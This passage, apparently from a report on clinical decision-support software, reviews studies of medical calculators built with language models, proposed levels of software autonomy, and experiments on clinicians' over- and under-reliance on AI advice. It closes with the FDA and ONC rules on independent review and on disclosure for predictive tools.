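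The language model can find the inputs in the note and pass them to an ordinary program instead of generating the digits of an answer itself. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write a short program for each of 55 medical calculators, using published formulas. They tested each program on eight examples and sent errors back for repair. A version of Qwen3-8B further trained for the task then extracted the inputs from each patient's note.

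For an 87-year-old man weighing 48 kg with a creatinine of 1.4, the program used the Cockcroft-Gault formula and correctly calculated a creatinine clearance of 25.2 mL/min. It will give the same answer every time for these inputs. Across 1,100 test cases, the method was right 87% of the time, compared with 69% when the specially trained Qwen3-8B produced the answers itself.

Of the 146 remaining errors, 80 involved a wrong input. In one of these, a patient took atorvastatin, which the answer key treats as evidence of high cholesterol. The model did not infer high cholesterol from the drug, so the program counted two risk factors instead of three and gave a heart-risk score of 4 instead of 5.

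The other 66 arose after the model had extracted the inputs correctly. One program converted doses between steroids by searching for the drug's name. It looked for "cortisone" first, found those letters inside "hydrocortisone," and used the wrong conversion, giving 4.89 mg of dexamethasone instead of 6.03 mg. A doctor would see a plausible dose with two decimal places. The bug would affect every patient on hydrocortisone, so one test patient on the drug would expose it, which makes it easier to find than a language model's occasional error.

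Eight examples were evidently too few. A hospital could do better by testing each program on every drug, unit and cutoff it handles, and by adding the checks Mui and colleagues suggest, such as displaying the dose per kilogram and blocking doses outside a set range. The hospital would still have to check whether the weight in the chart is right, whether the model chose the right calculator, and whether the child needs the drug at all, because a calculator can give the correct dose of metronidazole for a child who doesn't need it.

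### When the software prepares the order

AI Consult gives advice, and the clinician writes the prescription. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for software that may do more than advise. The examples here are invented.

| Level | Name | Example with amoxicillin |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Displays a dosing table |
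| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends a dose for this child |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Fills in the order for a clinician to approve |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Sends the order itself, within set limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Changes the treatment as the child's condition changes |

AI Consult fits A1. In the trial, officers could copy parts of its advice into their notes, but they still had to decide what to order.

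A clinician approves the treatment at both A1 and A2, but at A1 they must enter the dose themselves, such as "1,360 mg", and nothing is prescribed until they do. At A2 the order is already complete and needs only a click. Liu and Liu therefore require the approval to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. Informed approval is the difficult part, because a screen that shows only the drug and the total dose gives the clinician little to check. Adding the weight, its date and the dose per kilogram makes a quick check possible.

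At A3, nobody approves the individual order before it takes effect, so nobody can judge the recommendation beforehand. That is the one check that has remained possible with nearly every system so far, however secret or complicated. Safety then depends on testing before use, limits on what the software may do, and someone watching the results. Liu and Liu propose a written record of the software's permissions, evidence from the place where it will operate, and a way to reduce or suspend its authority when conditions change. They do not claim that software is ready for this, and they consider it acceptable to stay at A1 or A2.

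The levels apply to each task separately. A clinic could let software send routine appointment reminders by itself and still require a clinician to write every prescription for a child.

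## Experiments on how clinicians use advice they cannot verify

Clinicians who use a system like the AI Clinician or AI Consult can rarely recompute its advice or review what it is based on, so safety depends largely on how well they judge the recommendation. Researchers study this judgment by giving clinicians test cases, showing them advice for some of the cases, and comparing their decisions with and without it.

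Clinicians can follow wrong advice (over-reliance) or reject correct advice (under-reliance). Even advice they don't follow can affect what they notice or consider. Developers often add explanations, hoping these will lead clinicians to follow correct advice and reject wrong advice.

### Sepsis doses with and without an explanation

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients with sepsis. Each doctor treated 16 patients on a computer, the first four for practice. For some patients the doctors saw only the medical data. For others they also saw a graph of what other doctors had given similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommended doses, or those doses with an explanation.

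When doctors saw the AI's doses, the fluid they prescribed differed by an average of 90 mL an hour from what doctors without advice prescribed for the same patients. When they also saw an explanation, the difference was 85 mL, so the explanation had no measurable extra influence. With the graph of other doctors' doses, the difference was 70 mL, which could be due to chance. These figures include both increases and decreases, without offsetting one against the other, and nobody knows the right dose for these patients. The experiment therefore shows that the advice changed treatment, but not whether it improved treatment or whether the explanation helped anyone reject a bad dose.

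The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups, called states, and the explanation listed the five measurements that best matched the average for the patient's state. From this list, a doctor can see why the software put the patient in that group, but not why patients in the group should get a particular dose. Several doctors said the listed measurements made little physiological sense.

Doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness. Neither these ratings nor the doctors' general attitude to AI predicted how closely they followed the explained advice. A hospital that surveys its staff about an explanation may therefore learn little about how the explanation affects prescriptions.

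### Accepting part of a recommendation

*Quantifying the impact* recorded doses but not the reasoning behind them. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 24 intensive care clinicians from one American hospital system thought aloud while treating four patients with sepsis. The researchers had retrained the AI Clinician on newer data and picked cases in which its advice differed from what doctors had most often done.

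The clinicians treated their first patient without advice. For the second they saw a recommendation in plain text, for the third they also saw a chart of the measurements behind the patient's state, and for the fourth they saw five treatments ranked by the software's score. They then chose whether to increase, decrease or maintain each of the two treatments.

Clinicians' choices matched the AI's recommendation about 42% of the time when they saw it, whichever display they used, and 33% of the time when they did not. The charts did not increase agreement, but clinicians rated the AI as more useful and more reassuring with the charts than without them. Some of that difference may come from growing familiarity, because everyone saw the displays in the same order.

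The clinicians also found the cases harder when they saw the ranked treatments than when they had no AI. One had assumed that a recommendation was based on the pressure in the large veins near the heart. The chart instead highlighted a blood test of kidney function, and the clinician spent "a little bit more mental energy" guessing why. The explanation redirected the clinician's attention, but it is unclear whether that helped.

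Half of the 24 clinicians negotiated with the advice, as the researchers put it. For example, they accepted the fluid but not the vasopressor, changed the dose, or waited to see whether fluid alone would work. Seven ignored the AI throughout, three either followed it completely or overrode it, and two accepted some part of it every time. Eleven said they would want to examine the patient further, for instance by raising the legs to see whether more fluid would help, which would give them evidence the software did not have.

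When doctors follow only part of a recommendation, the software's claimed benefit is harder to assess. If a doctor gives the recommended vasopressor dose but doubles the fluid, the AI Clinician's estimates no longer apply to the treatment the patient receives.

### Why agreement measures neither trust nor safety

Agreement is a tempting measure of how well clinicians and software work together because it is easy to count. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and three doctors respond to them differently. For simplicity, assume that a doctor who rejects wrong advice always chooses the right treatment, and one who rejects right advice always chooses a wrong one.

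| Doctor | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Agreement | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80 |
| B | 80 | 0 | 80% | 100 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 80% | 60 |

Doctors B and C agree with the software equally often, but C makes 40 wrong decisions and B makes none. Doctor A agrees most often and is less safe than B. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore uses a stricter standard than agreement, based on whether people can tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Measuring that requires knowing which advice was wrong, which a hospital often cannot know when the doctor decides.

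Clinicians can agree with a recommendation without trusting it. The clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* matched a third of the recommendations without seeing them. On a real ward, a doctor might also accept advice they distrust because overriding it takes extra clicks.

### Improving on poor advice

Because the correct treatment was not known, Sivaraman and colleagues asked five sepsis specialists to rate every possible treatment for six difficult cases. They then tested 228 American critical care physicians, who chose among 14 to 16 treatments for each case. The advice came from a newer model that finds similar past patients and favors the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. In an off-policy evaluation, the model scored higher than doctors across all patients taken together, but not in several kinds of complex case, where doctors most want help.

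Each physician saw one format of advice and also treated one patient without any.

| Advice | Chose a top-rated treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself, though their lead over physicians without advice could be due to chance. They did clearly better than physicians who saw options to avoid. Sivaraman and colleagues had expected the opposite, because earlier research suggested that less prescriptive advice makes people think for themselves.

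The single recommendation caused some over-reliance. Physicians who saw it chose exactly that treatment 27% of the time, compared with 8% when they had no advice, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. But poor advice also seemed to lead physicians to choose treatments one step away from it, such as the same amount of fluid without the vasopressor. These treatments were much more likely to be top-rated than those further away.

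Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation." The result is encouraging, but it comes from only six cases and may depend on how close the best treatments were to the recommendations. If the best treatment had been far from the recommendation, moving one step would not have reached it.

The list of options to avoid shows that software can influence physicians without recommending a treatment. When this advice was poor, the list could include a good treatment. Physicians then chose a listed treatment 4% of the time, compared with 16% without advice. Counting accepted recommendations would not detect this kind of harm.

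The single recommendation may have worked best because it was quick to read and made physicians reconsider. Seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder, and five of them had seen this format. One felt watched and judged. If that feeling explains the benefit, it might fade after a few months of daily use.

### Stopping dangerous doses in a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 38 physicians treated a mannequin in a simulation room in London. They had a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each physician saw six patients and chose doses before and after seeing advice that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had invented the advice and made it unsafe for two of the six patients by recommending extreme overdoses or underdoses,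 such as a large increase in vasopressors for a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves.

Physicians were asked whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses, or 92% counting cases in which they asked for a second opinion. They also said they would stop 29% of the safe doses.

The false rejections would matter more in practice, where unsafe advice should be rarer. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and physicians behaved the same way, they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. After hundreds of needless interventions, they would probably intervene less often and might then miss more of the unsafe doses.

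The screen displayed four kinds of explanation with every recommendation. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, tracked the eye movements of 19 of the physicians. They looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Most of the extra looks went to the recommendation. They looked at each explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe. That difference could be due to chance, but 19 physicians are too few to rule out a real effect.

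There is no sign that the explanations helped these physicians catch the unsafe doses. The physicians also didn't look more at the chart or the monitor after seeing unsafe advice. This may not have been carelessness, because they had just examined the patient and may have remembered enough to recognize an extreme dose. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but how highly they rated each kind of explanation was unrelated to how often they looked at it.

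### Wrong advice about antidepressants

The unsafe doses in the simulation were meant to look wrong to most specialists. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested subtler errors on 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. Under the guidelines, this antidepressant is less suitable for such patients, but it is not an absurd choice.

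The clinicians chose drugs for five cases without advice and 12 with it. The researchers had invented the advice and made a third of it wrong. Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as a best choice (1 point), a fair one (0.5) or a poor one (0). Without advice, clinicians scored an average of 0.36.

| Explanation shown with the advice | Average score with right advice | Average score with wrong advice |
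|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| A statement that the advice was based on diagnosis codes | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Four items from the patient's history | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Prescribing rules relevant to the patient | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Overall, wrong advice lowered the score to 0.30, while right advice made no clear difference. No explanation protected clinicians from the wrong advice. Clinicians scored lowest when the explanation used items from the patient's history, and only then was the score clearly lower than without advice. This is possibly because every item was true of the patient, which can make a bad recommendation look well founded. But the differences between the explanations could be due to chance, so the experiment does not prove that the history items made matters worse.

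Under-reliance lowered scores more than over-reliance did. On cases where the advice was right, a clinician who always followed it would have scored 1, but the actual average was 0.38. This gap depends partly on the scoring method, which counted the opinions of five academic specialists as correct. The clinicians, who typically had ten years of experience, may have had reasons for preferring other drugs.

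Clinicians' trust in the advice also differed from how often they followed it. Those who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning followed the recommendation 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. Yet clinicians with greater familiarity tended to rate the advice as more helpful.

### Biased diagnoses and heatmaps

Over-reliance is easier to measure in diagnosis than in treatment because a diagnosis often has an accepted right answer. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed 457 hospital clinicians cases of sudden respiratory failure and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a reasonably accurate model, and others came from models the researchers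 had deliberately biased.

Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, which was a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

| | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

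Clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73%. Biased models lowered it by 11 percentage points, and adding a heatmap recovered about two of those points, which could be due to chance. A heatmap shows which part of an X-ray a model used, but a model can use the right part and still be wrong.

Experience partly protects clinicians from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

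The physicians in the simulated ward did much better, stopping 83% of the unsafe doses. The tasks differ in many ways, including that an extreme dose is far easier to recognize than a slightly wrong mammogram rating.

### Training physicians to question AI

One possible remedy is to teach physicians about AI's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group got recommendations without errors, and the other got recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six patients.

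The group given planted errors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores in those cases by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, around 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

This trial shows that trained physicians can still be misled by wrong advice, but it had no untrained group, so it does not show whether training helps. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the 14-point difference may come from not having a correct answer to help, rather than from being misled by a wrong one. The trial did not compare different explanations.

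### When a citation replaces the check

Language models can cite sources for their advice, which should let a doctor check what the advice is based on. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 71% of questions correctly on their own and 83% with a model's help. But citations changed how the physicians treated both good and bad advice.

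| | Without supporting citation | With supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: adopted the model's answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept own answer | 92% | 35% |

Physicians under-relied less on answers with citations but over-relied on them much more. They seem to have treated a citation more as a sign of quality than as something to check. The comparison was between answers with and without citations, so the cited answers may also have been more convincing in other ways.

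*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that explaining the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. This may be because a radiologist can compare each step with the image on the screen, whereas checking a citation means finding and reading another document. If so, an explanation should help most when it refers to something the clinician can check immediately, such as a lab result or the patient's weight.

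### Designs that may reduce over-reliance

Of these designs, showing how reliable each piece of advice is likely to be has the best evidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial to *Automation Bias*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six patients with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with a numerical rating averaged from three language models of different families.

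Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The lights also depend on other models detecting the error. They may easily detect a planted error, but if all three models share ChatGPT's mistake, the light will be green and the physician may become more confident in the wrong answer.

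Software can also require clinicians to enter their own decision before it shows its recommendation. The physicians in the simulated ward decided first for every patient, so the study had no comparison group to show whether this helped. Deciding first does let a hospital see when the software changed a decision and review those cases. But clinicians must enter a complete decision every time, even when they are busy and the case is simple.

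A third approach is to give doctors evidence and leave the decision to them. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) tried eight kinds of information with 25 physicians and six intensive care teams, including unusual features of the case and what other doctors had done. In one display, the doctor picked a treatment plan and then saw the estimated risk that the patient would need a second-line drug. Doctors valued information that told them something new and suited the decision they were making. But the study examined how doctors reasoned and did not establish that their decisions improved.

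In the survey of 228 physicians, lists of options did no better than a single recommendation, which is a reason not to assume that less prescriptive software is safer. The survey did not test this third approach, though, because labelling an option as one to consider or avoid still passes judgement on it. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing one simple recommendation first and letting doctors open further options, but nobody appears to have tested this design against the alternatives.

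### What vignettes cannot show about a busy ward

Most of these experiments used vignettes, which are written cases that a clinician treats on a screen. In the sepsis survey, physicians spent a median of 106 seconds on each case. They could give it their full attention, but they could not examine the patient, ask a colleague, or give a little fluid and return an hour later. Many clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* wanted to take these steps when they disagreed with the AI. Vignettes may exaggerate over-reliance because they remove ways of discovering that advice is wrong.

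These experiments may also understate how often clinicians follow wrong advice. Participants know that researchers are studying them, and in the tests with planted errors, usually between a quarter and a half of the advice was wrong. On a ward, a doctor might see hundreds of good recommendations before a bad one, with alarms sounding and other patients waiting. Even the experiment on a simulated ward had no time pressure and only one patient at a time.

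Colleagues also influence clinicians' decisions. In the simulation, the nurse tried up to three times to change each physician's decision about one unsafe dose. Two physicians, both junior, had planned to stop the dose but then let it through. Researchers could not have observed this with a vignette that had no nurse.

Results from real clinics can look quite different. At Penda Health, clinical officers ignored good red alerts from AI Consult more often than they followed bad ones.

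## The legal test of independent review in the United States and Europe

In most of the experiments, explanations did little to help clinicians reject wrong advice. US law nevertheless exempts much decision-support software from device regulation, but only if professionals can review the basis for its recommendations. European law has no such exemption, so software that uses a patient's data to guide treatment is generally a medical device there, however clearly its maker explains it.

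### The four conditions for exemption

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The FDA interprets it in a guidance document, which the agency reissued on 6 January 2026 and corrected on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but it tells developers how the agency intends to apply the law. Software is exempt if its purpose meets all four of these conditions:

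1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations," so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

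*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, distinguishes non-device CDS, which meets every condition for the exemption, from device CDS, which fails at least one. The law limits the exemption to software that advises professionals, so software that advises patients or their families never qualifies.

The government can also withdraw the exemption from particular software. The health secretary must first give notice, take comments, and find that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

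### Reviewing the basis without recomputing

To meet the review condition, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients. They should list the inputs and explain how to obtain them and how good the data must be. They should also describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, including the data and the study results. For each patient, the software should show the relevant information and flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

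Nothing on this list would let a doctor recompute the result. The FDA wants adequate background information "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary," so a company can keep its formula secret and still qualify. The developer of a PREVENT calculator, for example, could list the patient's age, blood pressure and cholesterol, describe the 3.3 million people in the validation study and report the C-statistic. The doctor could consider whether the patient resembles those people, but could not discover that a programmer had entered the blood pressure coefficient as 0.0336 instead of 0.336, because the coefficients would not be disclosed.

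Displaying the inputs would help with other errors. A program that showed "weight 181 kg, unexpected value" would give a nurse a good chance of catching the confusion between pounds and kilograms. If SystmOne had listed "non-smoker" beside a smoker's score, a GP who knew the patient and read the line might have noticed the mistake.

### What changed from 2022

The law has not changed since 2022, but the FDA now interprets it more leniently. In its 2022 guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA treated any risk score for a specific disease as too specific to count as a mere recommendation.

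| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score for a specific disease | Device | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules for some long-term scores |
| A single recommended treatment | Device | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Time-critical decisions | Failed the recommendation and review conditions | Fail the review condition |
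| Account of how the software works | Summary of the logic or methods | Summary of the general approach, which may include the logic |

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA moved the restriction on time-critical decisions from one condition to another and still regulates software for such decisions as a device. The 6 January version of the guidance also kept a reference to time-critical decisions under the recommendation condition, possibly by oversight, according to a commentary in the National Law Review. The FDA deleted the reference on 29 January.

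The last row affects checking more directly. In 2022 the FDA asked developers to summarize their software's logic or methods. Developers may now describe only the general approach, such as "statistical modeling," at a level of detail that suits the user. The agency also warns against information overload, a fair concern for busy doctors. It still says that doctors benefit from seeing how the logic applied to their patient, but developers now have more room to leave this out.

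The FDA also dropped its 2022 warning that a single recommendation may cause more automation bias than a list of options. The survey of 228 critical care physicians did not support that warning.

### From one blood pressure reading to hourly heart rates

The software's legal status can depend on how often it receives a vital sign. The FDA counts a single blood pressure result, such as 120/80, as medical information, and it generally does not regard routine vital signs from separate visits as a pattern. It does regard hourly heart rates and oxygen readings as a pattern, so software that analyzes them is a device. The agency acknowledges a continuum between one reading and continuous monitoring but does not say how many readings make a pattern.

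| What the software does | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Matches a patient with high blood pressure to current treatment guidelines | Exempt if the doctor can review the basis |
| Lists cholesterol drugs based on cholesterol levels and demographics | Exempt if the doctor can review the basis |
| Suggests several intravenous fluids based on daily blood chemistry | Exempt if the doctor can review the basis |
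| Predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily heart rate, oxygen and blood pressure | Device, because the output is specific and supports an urgent decision |
| Alerts staff to deterioration using hourly heart rate and oxygen | Device, for the same reasons and because it analyzes a pattern |
| Sounds an alarm for sepsis based on the patient's medical information | Device, because the output is specific and supports an urgent decision |

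A program's legal status does not depend on how hard its calculation is. The invented ranking of three blood pressure drugs used one heart rate and some subtraction, which any doctor could do. The FDA might still regard the program as a device if it fetched the heart rate every hour and updated the ranking. A model with a million fitted parameters could qualify for the exemption if it used one blood pressure reading and the developer described the inputs, data and validation well enough.

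The Hypotension Prediction Index analyzes the waveform from an arterial line, so it is a device regardless of what Edwards discloses. The Epic Sepsis Model looks much like the FDA's sepsis example, although the agency does not name products. The AI Clinician would also have trouble qualifying as non-device software, because it recommends specific doses for patients who may need treatment within minutes.

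### Risk over years and risk over hours

The FDA gives the example of software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and the blood level of BNP, which rises when the heart is under strain. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for this software, but it would if the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

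This policy, called enforcement discretion, is weaker than an exemption. The long-term calculator is still legally a device, but the FDA has chosen not to enforce device requirements for it. A later administration could reverse that choice without new legislation.

The FDA offers this leniency when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A program that recommended only a thiazide would not qualify if an amlodipine-type drug were equally reasonable for the patient. It would have to present both. Before a product goes on sale, its developer will usually decide whether only one option is appropriate.

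It makes sense to distinguish ten-year predictions from 24-hour ones when considering whether a doctor can review their basis. A doctor can read about the equation behind a ten-year risk of 7.2% before the next appointment, but may have to act immediately on a warning about the next 24 hours. However, errors in long-term predictions take longer to notice. A hospital will know within a day whether a heart attack predicted for the next 24 hours occurred, whereas SystmOne's wrong scores went unnoticed for years.

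### Two ranked lists of drugs

A ranked list of treatments can qualify for the exemption. The FDA gives two examples, a program that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a patient's cancer and one that ranks treatments for depression. Both compare the patient's diagnosis and demographics with a database of clinical studies, and in both cases the doctor has time to think. The programs differ almost entirely in what they show the doctor.

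The chemotherapy program passes the test because its developer explains how it selected the studies, provides the full reports, and summarizes the strength of each study, including the number of patients and whether it was randomized. The doctor also sees the basis for the ranking, the studies that most closely match the patient, and the warnings from the drug labels.

The depression program fails the review condition even though it shows the doctor which inputs it used. It does not give access to the full study reports, identify the studies that most closely match the patient, or show the warnings on the labels.

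Suppose both programs rank drug A first for a 72-year-old, mainly because of two trials in people under 50. With the program that passes the test, the doctor can find the trials, notice the ages and decide that drug B is safer, while the program that fails shows only that A ranks above B. Even with the program that passes, the doctor may still be unable to recompute the ranking, because the developer could explain its basis in words without giving the weight of each study.

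ATHENA, with its layers of explanation, comes close to what the FDA wants. Another of the FDA's failing examples, software that recommends follow-up after a mammogram, fails partly because doctors do not learn which variables mattered most for the recommendation. The Boston University model would need more work, because its developers would have to show what made a patient's neighbors similar to the patient.

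In the Skounakis case too, a program that displayed label warnings beside each drug, as the chemotherapy program does, would have shown Sotillo the warning against using Cytomel for weight loss.

### What happens to software that fails

The FDA regulates software that fails the test as a medical device. The developer may need the agency's clearance or approval before selling it, depending on the software's risk and whether a similar product is already on the market. Developers of exempt software decide for themselves that it meets the conditions and can sell it without asking the FDA.

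A company can therefore sell a score that no doctor can review, provided the FDA reviews the evidence instead. Edwards did this with the Hypotension Prediction Index, which the FDA authorized in 2018. The agency's review may catch problems that a doctor could not, but it does not guarantee that a score is sound, as later criticism of the data used to develop the index shows.

The program in the depression example fails the test only because of what its developer withholds. If the developer added the study reports, identified the closest matches and displayed the label warnings, the program would become exempt, even if its ranking was no better. The doctor could more easily spot a bad ranking, but no regulator would test the program before sale.

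### The objection from industry

Industry lawyers attacked the 2022 guidance for adding restrictions that Congress had not written. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* argues that under the wording of the law, software meets the recommendation condition if it supports or provides recommendations, which a risk score or a single recommended drug can do. In BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*, the regulatory lawyer Brad Thompson makes a similar complaint about time-critical decisions, and argues that the restrictions hamper developers and the physicians who use their products. McCarty (2026) writes in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance* that the guidance "set a dismal record for pushback."

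The lawyers have a good case on the single recommendation. "Consider a thiazide" is a recommendation in ordinary English, whether or not a second drug appears below it. The 2022 rule also gave developers a reason to add a weaker option just to make a list. The FDA has now partly conceded the point, but through enforcement discretion, which leaves its reading of the law unchanged.

The FDA's position on urgency is easier to defend now that it rests on the review condition, because disclosure does not help a professional who has no time to read it. But Covington notes that the agency has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. A developer can be fairly sure that a sepsis alarm qualifies, but not whether advice that a doctor should act on by the end of the day does. The commentary in the National Law Review warns that the term could cover many health care settings.

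Covington also finds that the guidance barely addresses AI. The FDA mentions AI only as one of the methods a developer might describe, and does not explain how to describe the basis for a language model's advice. The developer of a tool like AI Consult could disclose its prompt and trial results, but not which parts of the model's training produced a particular alert.

### The objection from safety researchers

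Safety researchers worry that the test gives more weight to explanations than to results. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue that software that explains a black box afterward gives only the appearance of understanding, and that regulators should focus on whether the system is safe and effective. The experiments on clinicians support this concern, especially the one in which citations made physicians more likely to accept a language model's wrong answers.

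The law requires the software to be intended to enable review, but it doesn't require doctors to carry out that review. The FDA writes that some developers may need usability tests to check whether their design meets the condition, but it does not require them from every developer. A test with planted errors, like the ones researchers have run, would show whether doctors can use the information to reject bad advice. Requiring software to pass such a test would set a higher standard than disclosure, and many current explanations would probably fail.

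Disclosure also depends on the developer's own figures. Before the University of Michigan tested the first Epic Sepsis Model, a doctor who reviewed the basis for its recommendations would have seen only Epic's results, which were much better than Michigan's. Even an accurate plain-language summary of Epic's results would have been misleading about how well the model worked.

Language models raise a different problem, because one product can give both exempt and regulated kinds of advice in the same conversation. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter found that two widely used models readily gave the kind of advice the FDA regulates, including in emergencies. Even if a product is labeled only for non-urgent decisions, a clinician can still use it for a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing.

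These objections conflict with the industry's. If the FDA exempted every program that supports a doctor, fewer products would face an outside test, but if it required device review for all of them, a hospital might wait months for a simple reminder that a patient with asthma should not take certain beta-blockers. The agency tries to decide which programs need review based on urgency and type of data. These are easier to judge in advance than accuracy, but they only roughly indicate how much harm an error could do.

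### Disclosure rules for American health records

A second set of federal rules covers the record systems in which most decision support runs. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies these systems. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programs. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified technology, according to MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*.

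The HTI-1 rule added disclosure duties for predictive tools. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) quotes the rule's definition of these tools, which covers technology that derives relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, recommendation or similar output. The definition does not depend on how risky the tool is or whether the FDA considers it a device, so a learned ranking of blood pressure drugs and a sepsis alarm would both count.

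Developers of certified systems had to make 31 facts, called source attributes, available for each predictive tool they supplied. These facts included who had built and funded the tool, what data it was trained on, which uses were out of scope, how well it performed, and how the developer would monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) states that users had to be able to read a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

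For decision support based directly on research or guidelines, the older list of attributes was much shorter and covered the citation, developer, funding source and release or revision date. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) names vital signs among the data that such tools must be able to use.

These rules applied no matter who had built the model. ONC explains that if an electronic health record company supplied another firm's predictive tool as part of its certified product, it had to provide the attributes for that tool too. Like the FDA's review condition, the rules required a description of the model but not its coefficients.

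A new ONC rule, HTI-5, repeals the duties for predictive tools. ONC announced it on 26 October 2026, and the rule takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. The old duties formally remain until then. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule removes both the source attributes and the risk management requirements. It also removes 14 certification criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged. The government estimates that the whole rule will save $1.55 billion.

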